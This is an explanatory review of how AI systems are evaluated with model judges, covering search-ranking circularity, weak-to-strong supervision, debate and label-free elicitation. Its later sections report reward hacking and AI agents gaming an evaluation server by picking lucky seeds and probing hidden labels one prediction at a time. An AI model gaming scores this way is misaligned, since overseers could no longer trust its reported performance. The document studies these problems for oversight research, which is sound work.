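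For a second run, the same team re-ranked the organizers' baseline run with a language model's grades. This moved it from 9th to 4th place by human labels and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's. In the simulation, re-ranking with UMBRELA also consistently improved runs, as measured by human labels. A team that wants better search results therefore has good reason to put such a judge in its system, even if it has no interest in gaming the competition.

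But when a system contains the judge, the judge's score exaggerates how good the system is. After UMBRELA re-ranked their results, 12 runs had a nearly perfect NDCG, above 0.95, by UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels. Because a re-ranked run already lists its passages in order of UMBRELA's grades, it loses points under UMBRELA's labels mainly by failing to retrieve passages that UMBRELA grades highly.

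Circularity may not explain the whole gap. Even before re-ranking, one outlying run scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's labels and 0.63 with human labels. The effect on rankings is clearest among the top 60, where UMBRELA and people disagreed on 18% of pairs, up from 8%.

The tau of −0.40 for the top five runs is much weaker evidence. Five runs make ten pairs, and a tau of −0.40 means that the two rankings disagree on seven of them. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on at least seven pairs 24% of the time. The result is consistent with UMBRELA providing no information about the order of these five runs, and it is far too weak to show that UMBRELA reverses the order.

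Among the top 20, tau fell only from 0.51 to 0.44, so most of the disagreement there existed before re-ranking. Re-ranking also makes runs more alike, which would make it harder for any second grader to reproduce the human order. To separate this effect from circularity, researchers could have an unrelated judge or a second team of assessors grade the re-ranked runs. If the new grader also disagreed with the original assessors on 18% of pairs, sharing a judge would not be the main cause of the disagreement.

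The simulation describes an extreme case, in which every team uses exactly the labels that the organizers use for scoring. Few of the runs submitted in 2024 contained a judge of this kind. Clarke and Dietz last revised their paper in January 2026 and left the figures from the June 2025 version unchanged.

### The judge as a ceiling

Soboroff, of NIST, one of Upadhyay's co-authors, objects to automatic labels for a more general reason. Deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task whether the decision goes into a ranking or an answer key. A model good enough to write the answer key is good enough to be the search system, and scoring another system against its labels measures how closely the two agree.

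A measure such as NDCG gives its highest score to any list that follows the order of the grades, because the grades define what counts as a good list. A system that improves on the judge must depart from the judge's grades somewhere, and it loses points for doing so. In the example with three passages, the order that people consider best scores 0.91 under the judge's grades, while the judge's own order scores 1.00.

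Human labels also limit the performance an evaluation can measure, as Soboroff acknowledges. Assessors make mistakes, and a second assessor scored against the first would not get a perfect score. But search systems are meant to match human judgment, whereas a model's labels cap measured performance at that model's own ability. When a better model appears, the old labels will make it look worse than the model that produced them.

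Even with a ceiling, a judge can be useful for comparing other systems. Suppose a judge classifies 90% of passages correctly as relevant or irrelevant, and two search systems classify 95% and 85% correctly. If all the errors are independent, the first system agrees with the judge on 86% of passages (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10) and the second on 78%, so the judge ranks them correctly. But a copy of the judge, which is also right 90% of the time, shares all its errors, so it agrees with the judge on 100% of passages and ranks above the system that is right 95% of the time.

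In 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues published an experiment in which the labels came from the competing systems. They picked documents at random from the pool the systems had retrieved and called them relevant. When they ranked the systems by these labels, the best systems looked like the worst. In one year's data, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document, compared with 3 for each irrelevant one. Later researchers explained that random selection therefore favoured documents that many systems had found, and penalized the best systems for finding documents that others had missed.

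Faggioli and colleagues considered two replies to the worry about circularity. The first reply is that the judge can be a much larger model than any search system could practically run. However, a system needs to run the larger model only on its few best candidates, as the re-ranked runs did. The second is that the judge may have information that the systems lack. If people supply that information, the evaluation still depends on people, and if a program can collect it, a search system probably can too.

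Soboroff accepts an exception similar to the second reply. A judge trained on human grades for the test topics can fairly score systems that have not seen those grades. The human grades make this possible, where a more powerful model could not, because they contain information the systems could not have worked out themselves.

### When a judge's validation expires

Soboroff's ceiling depends on the judge's ability, but an unchanged judge can also become less reliable as the systems it evaluates change. Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes how this happens in a cycle. Researchers first show that a judge agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then build the judge into new systems, which improves their results. The new systems share the judge's errors, so the earlier validation no longer applies to them, and the judge may rank an inferior system first.

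On this view, a correlation such as 0.89 is valid only for the systems, topics and human labels that produced it. Singh and colleagues found that mathematics judges lost accuracy on newer models' answers even though nobody had built the judges into those models. Dietz, by contrast, expects a judge to lose accuracy because its success leads developers to build it into the systems it assesses.

A plain-language version of the paper, *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, explains why common safeguards may not last. Organizers can combine several judges, vary the prompts or hide the labels, but developers can also train a system against several judges and varied prompts. Different companies also train their judges on much of the same text. The plain-language version describes fresh human judgment of current systems in every round of evaluation as the only lasting check.

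Human judgments can also be part of the cycle, since developers can train a system on old human labels. But before submitting its results for a new topic, a system can run a published judge on that topic, while a human assessor's decisions are not yet available.

The argument is still largely a prediction, based on the simulation and on evidence that judges favour related systems. No one has yet tracked one judge's agreement with people over several years of TREC. Such a record would show whether reliability falls as adoption spreads, and how fast. TREC has begun to treat judges as entries. NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025) list a relevance-judgment subtask, to which the coordinators submitted a majority vote among variants of UMBRELA.

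### ExecJudges and the old collections

In November 2026, Agichtein, Clarke and colleagues reported that short programs can do much of a judge's work. In their method, ExecJudges, Claude Opus 5.5 writes three Python programs for each topic. Each program searches a passage for words and patterns to answer set questions, such as whether the passage contains an exact answer. A fixed formula converts each program's answers into a grade, and the final label is the average of the three grades, rounded down.

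The programs cost $0.17 to $0.24 per topic to write and can then grade any number of passages without calling the model again. Agichtein and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with NIST's on four older TREC tasks.

| TREC task | Tau, all runs | Tau, ten best runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 2020 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 2021 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 2022 | 0.88 | 0.24 |

As with UMBRELA, agreement over all runs is a poor predictor of agreement about the best ones. In 2022, the programs and the assessors disagreed on the order of 17 of the 45 pairs among the top ten runs. When the researchers showed Claude 16 human-graded passages per topic, tau for those ten runs rose to 0.69. However, they had chosen the passages to cover every grade, which requires knowing the grades beforehand, and they kept the human grades for those passages when scoring the runs.

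An advantage of the programs is that people can read them. One program for the Salvation Army question looks for a sentence about the founding that includes 1865 or 1878. Claude chose those years, and if it had chosen wrong ones, the program would have marked down passages with the right answer. Such an error would be an example of Soboroff's ceiling, but an assessor could find it in the program and correct it.

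The programs also grade a topic's whole pool in less than a second, which is fast enough for a search system to run them on its own results. Agichtein and colleagues note that a developer could tune a system to the published rules, but they did not test this.

The seven collections in the study are old and their human grades are public, so Claude may have learned some of the grades in training, a possibility Soboroff raised about future models in 2024. This would make its programs look more accurate than they would be on new topics. Claude did not reproduce the grades wholesale, since showing it 16 of them per topic substantially improved its programs' agreement with the rest. It could still have remembered some, and the study includes no new topics to test this.

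The runs also date from 2019 to 2022, so few if any can have used a judge like UMBRELA as a component. High agreement on these runs is evidence about systems that do not share the judge's errors, and Dietz expects such systems to become less common. Researchers would need current runs, new topics and new human grades to test ExecJudges on the systems it would now have to rank.

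## Weak-to-strong training and debate: answers hidden from the method

A model may already have been trained on some of TREC's old human grades. Researchers who study how to supervise work that people cannot check try to keep the answers from the method they are testing. They pick tasks with known answers and use those answers only to score the result.

Hiding the answers from the method is the strongest defence of research scored by an oracle. A company that wants to train a model to write proofs too hard for its staff to follow cannot compare training methods on those proofs, because nobody could grade the results. It can, however, test methods on easier problems, using the known answers only for grading. A method that does well has shown that it does not need correct labels on those problems. Because the method could have failed, the test is not circular, provided the answers stay out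 of both training and selection. Eureka does not meet this condition, because its success measure was used to pick the winning program.

### Learning from a weaker model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how people could train models more capable than themselves. Since no such models were available, the OpenAI team had small models supervise large ones:

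1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset. This is the *weak supervisor*.
2. The weak supervisor labelled the other half, mistakes included, and they fine-tuned a large model, the *student*, on those labels.
3. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

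If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels scores 1. Like Eureka's normalized score, the ratio is unstable when the denominator is small. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by 0.5.

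A student can outperform its supervisor because it learned a lot before this training began. The weak labels only need to indicate which task to do, and doing the task properly may be easier for the student than reproducing the supervisor's mistakes. To get from 60% to 72%, the student must disagree with its supervisor on at least 12% of the test items. A score based on the supervisor's labels would count all of those disagreements as errors. This is the ceiling that Soboroff describes for search engines, and scoring against the hidden answers removes it.

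Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the share ranged from almost nothing with the smallest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On the human preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models, it was usually about 10%. The method did worst on this last task, which was the most similar to the tasks developers use human raters for.

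Burns and colleagues then added a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

### Where the correct answers still had an influence

The weak supervisor learned from correct labels, but this is part of the simulation, because the supervisor stands in for a person who also knows something about the task.

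Method development is a more serious way for the hidden answers to affect the results. Burns and colleagues disclose that they checked students against the correct answers "many times while iterating on methods". This is oracle selection by the researchers, who could drop ideas that scored badly. To limit the effect, they kept their largest model (GPT-4) and about half of the language datasets out of development, and tuned the training settings on smaller models and eight datasets.

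They also measured how much one leak of the correct answers would have improved the result. A student trained for too long starts to learn its supervisor's mistakes, so it matters when training stops. On the language tasks, the team chose when to stop by accuracy on held-out weak labels, which a real supervisor would have. When they used the correct answers to choose the best stopping point instead, PGR rose by about 10 percentage points. They call this "cheating" and say it is not a valid method. In the example above, that increase would add two points of accuracy.

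The balance of the labels is easier to miss. The researchers made right and wrong answers about equally common in each language dataset, and the confidence term assumed that half of the answers in each batch were right. On a task with no answer key, nobody would know the true share. The assumption made little difference on most datasets but helped significantly on a few. For unbalanced data, the researchers recommend estimating the share from the weak labels.

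### A small model's mistakes and a person's

Even if the experiments were clean in all these respects, we could still learn little from them about human supervisors, because the result depends on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. In a simplified experiment, students learned to ignore random errors and became much more accurate than their labels. When the errors followed a pattern the students could easily reproduce, they learned the errors too and improved little on their supervisor.

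In an extreme version, they put the weak label into the question, as in "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term. A future model that has read vast amounts of human writing may predict human mistakes far more easily than GPT-4 could predict those of a small model. If so, the published scores overstate how well human supervision would work, as the team acknowledges. They suggest a check with third-grade pupils as the supervisors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mathematical analysis, likewise traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to overtraining on its labels.

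Tasks with answer keys may also be unusually easy to learn from poor labels. The training text of GPT-4, the student model, probably included science quizzes much like those in the test, along with correct answers, whereas nobody has written down the answers to questions beyond human ability. The team tested this worry with image models pretrained without category labels. These models still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap when an older, weaker image classifier supervised them, so earlier exposure to answers is not essential.

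Difficulty is a separate obstacle. When the researchers trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on the test set as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. So when a method works on questions that people can check, researchers still have to test it on harder ones, task by task.

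### Debate over a text the judge cannot see

A weak supervisor might also do better with help. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge (a person or a model) picks one. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Many experiments use QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the usual design, in which both debaters read the text but the judge sees only their arguments. The benchmark's answer key then shows how often the judge was right. The debaters also swap sides and argue again, so that neither benefits from having the easier answer to defend.

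In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), model judges who saw a debate reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the text nor a debate. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This result was not guaranteed, because a more persuasive debater is also better at defending the wrong answer, and testing it required correct answers that were hidden from the method.

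The result depends on a tool that let debaters quote the text and showed the judge which quotations were genuine. The paper notes that without this tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. It also says that its strong and weak participants differ only in their access to information. A judge who sees the decisive sentence of a story will usually understand it, but may not understand the decisive line of a difficult proof. These experiments are therefore good evidence that debate can bring out facts the judge lacks, but much weaker evidence that it can make up for the judge's lack of ability.

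### Debate when the judge has the same information

Debate looks less effective without the hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, summarize earlier work in which debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that the usual comparison, *consultancy*, can overstate debate's advantage. In consultancy, a single model argues for an assigned answer, and it may be artificially unhelpful when it has to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

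Carro and colleagues ran their own test with claims about little-known science and technology, such as whether a certain line of research raises safety concerns. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim for three rounds. Judges chose an answer before and after reading the debate. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken view of the topic.

| Judge and procedure | Right before | Right after |
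|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The gain for individual people was statistically significant, but they started below 50%. Guessing at random the second time would also have raised their accuracy, to about 50%. The exact percentages fit 38 right answers from 92 judges at first and 53 afterward, and random guessing would give a result at least as far from half as 53 about one time in six. The debates clearly moved people away from their mistakes, but the evidence that they led people to the truth is weak for individuals and stronger for groups.

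The two models in the table began at 85%, so they hardly resembled a supervisor who cannot check the work. Debate brought no comparable gain in most other settings with model judges.

The best format may depend on how weak the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two advisers work through their disagreement together instead of debating. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can follow a step-by-step resolution but not an argument between two sophisticated opponents. Before choosing a format, a team would need to know roughly how its judge compares with its advisers, which is hard to measure on a task without known answers.

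Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model solves a problem, another criticizes the solution, the first replies, and a judge decides. The main finding is in the title. *Reward hacking* means earning a higher reward without doing the task better, as the policies trained on gpt-oss-120b's judgments did. An answer key helps expose it by showing that the share of correct solutions has not risen with the judge's scores. Debate does not eliminate reward hacking. Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which debaters learned both to solve more mathematics problems and to exploit the judge.

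### Training without any labels

Weak-to-strong training still needs a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without one. Their method, *internal coherence maximization*, has a pretrained model label a set of examples in whatever way makes the labels fit together best. It searches for labels that maximize

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

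Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can predict each label from all the others. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea, such as "this solution is correct". Labels would also be highly predictable if they were all the same, so the second term penalizes contradictions, such as two different answers to a question both counting as true. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises and may keep it otherwise, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on.

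The researchers then trained models on these labels and scored them on test questions with known answers.

| Task | Accuracy with the method's own labels | Accuracy with supplied labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is a mathematics solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Is a claim true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Did a man or a woman write a blog post? | 79.7% | 80.5% (authors' own information) |
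| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person per pair) |

The answers seem to have stayed hidden from the method. Wen and colleagues adjusted α according to how fast the search ran, without looking at validation labels. Because the results looked suspiciously good, they deleted the labels from the data files and reran the method, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code. People were right about the blog posts only about 60% of the time, so the method did better there than the researchers could have taught it to with their own labels, which is the situation this research is meant to prepare for.

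The last part of the study is weaker because it used neither an answer key nor human raters. The researchers used the method to train a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, and the resulting assistant on average matched one trained with human labels. The scores came from a reward model built on Claude 4 Opus, so the result shows agreement with another of the company's reward models.

The method finds whichever concept is already salient in the model. To demonstrate this, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun. Accuracy was no better than guessing, because what the model has learned about good poems doesn't involve the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches the compatible conclusion that debate and several label-free methods should work when the pretrained model already approximates the process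 that generated the data well.

### When another idea is more prominent than the truth

Benchmarks may hide this weakness, because in most of them correctness is the most obvious difference between answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several label-free methods, along with methods that learn from easy labelled examples, on datasets built so that correctness is not the most obvious difference. In place of the coherence search, it used a procedure that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) had compared such simpler methods with the coherence search and found that this procedure's labels were similarly accurate.

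When the researchers added a note that a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. They also asked which politicians' statements were true, but nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning. Given a mix of mathematics and political opinions, the methods were about as confident about the opinions, which have no correct answer, as about the mathematics.

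A test with computer commands produced a more encouraging result. The aim was to rank malicious commands below safe ones after training on data that was at least 99% safe, as real data often is, and the score was the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. No label-free method scored above 0.75. But a simple classifier trained to tell true from false using only statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model. Training on a trivially checkable task therefore transferred to a useful one, though the same approach scored only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

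The correct answers had some influence here as well. Several methods read the model's internal activity, and the researchers chose which layer to read by its accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems. Some of these methods can separate true statements from false ones without indicating which group is which, and the researchers used the correct answers to tell which was which. A team without answers would have to guess, and a wrong guess would turn 80% accuracy into 20%. The reported scores, some of them already poor, are therefore slightly higher than these methods would achieve in use.

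Canavan and colleagues point to what they call silent failures. On a benchmark, researchers can use the answer key to see that a method has sorted statements by politics rather than truth. But people want such methods for cases that have no key, where the labels would look just as coherent. Testing against hidden answers can show that a method works on the tasks tested, but not that the next task lacks an idea more prominent than the truth.

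### AI agents that search for a high score

The defence of hidden answers depends on researchers looking at the score only occasionally. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, could look as often as they liked. The agents had to find better ways for a very small model to supervise a larger one at predicting which chat response people prefer. They could not see the labels, but they could send predictions to a server and receive the PGR.

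Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Some of the agents' methods were sensible, such as giving more weight to examples where the weak label agreed with the strong model's internal activity. But Wen and colleagues point out that unlimited scoring had turned the test set into a validation set, and the agents also found ways to exploit it.

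One way to exploit the scoring was to train the same method many times with different random seeds, keep the best-scoring model, and use it to train the next one. If PGR varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 100 seeds will score about 0.1 above average although the method is unchanged. Another was to change one prediction and see whether the score rose. With 1,000 test items and a 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, correcting one answer raises PGR by 0.005, so each of these queries reveals a label. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours of work.

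The agents also found shortcuts in other datasets. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and in programming, an agent could run the code. Some of these shortcuts worked equally well on test questions that the researchers had deliberately made different from the training questions. A harder set of problems can contain the same shortcut if it is built the same way, much as J1's test pairs were built the same way as its training pairs.

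The team therefore applied two methods found on the chat data to mathematics and programming. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human baseline for programming. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programming. The researchers could adjust settings for the new datasets, though not the methods themselves, so the test was not fully independent. Still, lucky seeds on the chat data can't explain a score of 0.94 on a different subject. The best method was a real discovery, but its score of 0.97 on the chat data was a poor predictor of its performance on programming.

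A trial closer to actual use went less well. The team applied one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78 in the search, to helpfulness data for Claude Sonnet 4. The method gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they had not found a good way to extract the larger model's own preferences, and they tried only one method. They also conclude that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

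A follow-up from August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The rules prevented the agents from copying good behaviour from a stronger model. The best methods greatly reduced each fault. The improvement also held on test data unlike the search data and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results are better evidence of transfer than a high score in the search itself.

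The best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But each researcher submitted one idea, while the agents could revise theirs after seeing results. Eureka's comparison with human reward designers has the same flaw.

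## Estimating a judge's accuracy with few trusted labels or none

In the weak-to-strong experiments, an answer key covered every test question, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly. On an open-ended task, a team may have trusted labels for only a few hundred items, or for none. How much the team can learn about its judge's accuracy then depends on where any trusted labels come from and what the team is willing to assume.

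### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a judge marks each answer as good or bad. Its *sensitivity* is the share of good answers that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a share θ of the answers is good, the judge's pass rate is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity),

because it rightly passes some good answers and wrongly passes some bad ones. Solving for θ gives

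θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges.

A judge might have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, measured on checkable tasks, and pass 70% of answers on an open-ended task. The corrected estimate of the share of good answers is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.4/0.6, or 66.7%. But bad answers may be harder to spot on the open-ended task. If specificity there is only 0.5, the true share is 0.2/0.4, or 50%.

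The judge passes 70% of answers in both cases, so the team can't tell from its verdicts that the estimate is 17 points too high. With the error rates from the checkable tasks, the judge should pass between 30% and 90% of any large set of answers, so a pass rate of 20% would show that the error rates had changed. If the pass rate stays within that range, the team can detect a change only by measuring the error rates on the open-ended task with human labels.

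Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction and state that it requires the judge's error rates to be the same where they are measured and where they are used. In their test on Chatbot Arena votes, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. But they measured the error rates on a random tenth of the same votes, so this condition was bound to hold, apart from sampling error.

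Correcting two models' scores with one shared set of judge error rates can fail even within one benchmark. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two smaller models' answers to biology questions with a known key. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 1.09 for answers from Gemma 3, where a sum of 1 means that the verdicts carry no information. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The correction divides by the sum minus 1, so when the sum is close to 1, a small mistake in the error rates becomes a large mistake in the result.

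Even correct error rates come with sampling error. If the team has human labels for m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones, and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the variance of the corrected figure is about

[θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀] / (sens + spec − 1)².

With 100 labels of each kind and the example's original error rates, the margin of error is about 8 points. If the team ignored the judge and averaged 200 human labels from a random sample of the task, the margin would be 6.5 points. According to the formulas of Lee and colleagues, if half the answers are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise than the plain human average. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat the human average there, although Claude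 Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

If the human labels come from a random sample of the task itself, the team can skip the error rates. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages the judge's verdicts over many items and then adds the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled sample:

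estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ judgeᵢ + (1/n) Σⱼ (humanⱼ − judgeⱼ).

N is the number of items with only the judge's verdict, and n is the number with both the judge's verdict and a human label. Verdicts are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose the judge with a specificity of 0.5 passes 70% of 10,000 answers, and people label another 200.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 90 | 10 |
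| People fail | 50 | 50 |

People pass 100 of the 200 and the judge passes 140, so the average difference is −0.20 and the estimate is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The team gets the right answer without knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

It gains no precision, however. The margin of error is 7.1 points, against 6.9 for the human labels alone, because this judge is wrong so often that the difference is as hard to measure as the pass rate. A refined version multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ, chosen to minimize the variance:

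estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the N items − judge's average on the n items).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives the original formula. The best value here is about 0.47, which reduces the margin to 6.2 points. Matching that without the judge would take about 246 human labels, so the 10,000 verdicts save about 46 labels.

The sample must come from the items that the claim is about. Suppose the team instead labelled 200 answers from an easier set, in which 80% are good. With the same error rates, the judge would pass 82% of them. The average difference would then be −0.02, and the estimate for the harder set would be 68% instead of 50%. Lee and colleagues point out that their correction still works under this kind of shift, because it needs only stable error rates. A team should therefore correct for error rates if its labelled set has an unusual share of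 good answers, but label a random sample if it doubts that its judge's error rates are stable.

In the biology comparison, where the judge's error rates differed between the two models, the refined version of prediction-powered inference used separate labels for each model and correctly put Gemma ahead. However, it overstated the lead, estimating 14.9 points with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, when the true lead was 4.8. Fiedler concludes that every estimate should be treated with caution when a judge is this poor.

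### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings. If ρ is the correlation between the human and the judge's scores, then even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, n human labels can be worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the example ρ² is 0.19, so the 200 labels could never be worth more than 247.

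The paper's main theorem is that if a judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then ρ² is at most one half and the judge can at best double the value of the human labels. Suppose a model gives good answers 95% of the time and the judge's verdicts are right 95% of the time. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model has failures, so its verdicts are little help in estimating how many failures there are. A judge that passed every answer would also be right 95% of the time, but would save no human labels.

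The theorem assumes pass-or-fail scores, labels drawn at random and an estimate that is right on average. For judges that return a probability instead of a verdict, the researchers proved a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference. A judge can do better if judging is much easier than the task. For example, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could make each human label worth up to four.

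In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The judges date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the models that people most want to evaluate, and the theorem depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the model it evaluates.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee that raw scores will rank models correctly. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of each model's answers could still overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5, so its uncorrected scores reliably rank two models only when the gap between them is above 10 points. On yes-or-no questions, the ranking can even reverse. If several models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus others, each additional correct answer disagrees with the judge and lowers the model's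 score, so the best model ranks last. This is an extreme form of the ceiling that Soboroff describes for search systems.

### Bounds on the judge's error rates

With only a few dozen human labels, estimates of a judge's sensitivity and specificity can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by restricting the judge's two error rates to a plausible range. The method finds the failure rate and the error rates within that range that together make all the human and automatic labels most probable.

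The bounds come from the human labels. If people found 20 failures and the judge caught 16 of them, the method assumes that the judge catches between 67% and 87% of failures, a 75% credible interval. The interval narrows with more labels.

When the researchers estimated how often a model gave unsafe responses, the bounds reduced the average squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods, roughly as much as 10% more human labels would. Setting separate bounds for groups of items with similar judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

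The estimate will be somewhat biased if the true error rates lie outside the bounds. The researchers analyzed the simplest case, in which the error rates are fixed at assumed values, and found that this bias remains however much data the team collects. When failures are rare, a wrong assumption about the false alarm rate biases the estimate most. The method therefore makes better use of labels from the task but cannot replace them. In the example above, bounds taken from checkable tasks could exclude the true specificity of 0.5, and the estimate would again be too high. Shen and colleagues leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work.

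### Agreement among judges without trusted labels

A team with no trusted labels can still measure how often several judges agree. In 1979 Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate raters' error rates from their votes alone. Their method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate how probable each label is, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. The method assumes that raters err independently given the true label, so the probability of a set of votes, given that label, is the product of the probabilities of the individual votes.

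A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂, on good and bad answers alike. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent, their agreement A₁₂ satisfies

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

Three judges give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If every pair agrees on 82% of items, (2a − 1)² is 0.64, so the judges are either all 90% accurate or all 10% accurate. The equations allow both solutions because judges that are wrong 90% of the time would agree with each other just as often. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, chooses the solution that agrees with the majority vote.

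Two judges on one set of items are too few to estimate accuracy without trusted labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), a study of programmers' comments about AI, had only two language models as raters and used 400 human labels to anchor the calculation. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers apply them to two groups with different shares of true cases, and if the tests' error rates are the same in both groups. Each group supplies three independent frequencies, so there are six to solve for six unknowns: the share of true cases in each group, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

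For AI judges, the two groups might be answers from a strong model and a weak one, but Fiedler's biology results show that a judge's error rates can differ between models. If the groups were checkable tasks and open-ended tasks, assuming equal error rates would mean assuming the transfer claim that the team wanted to test.

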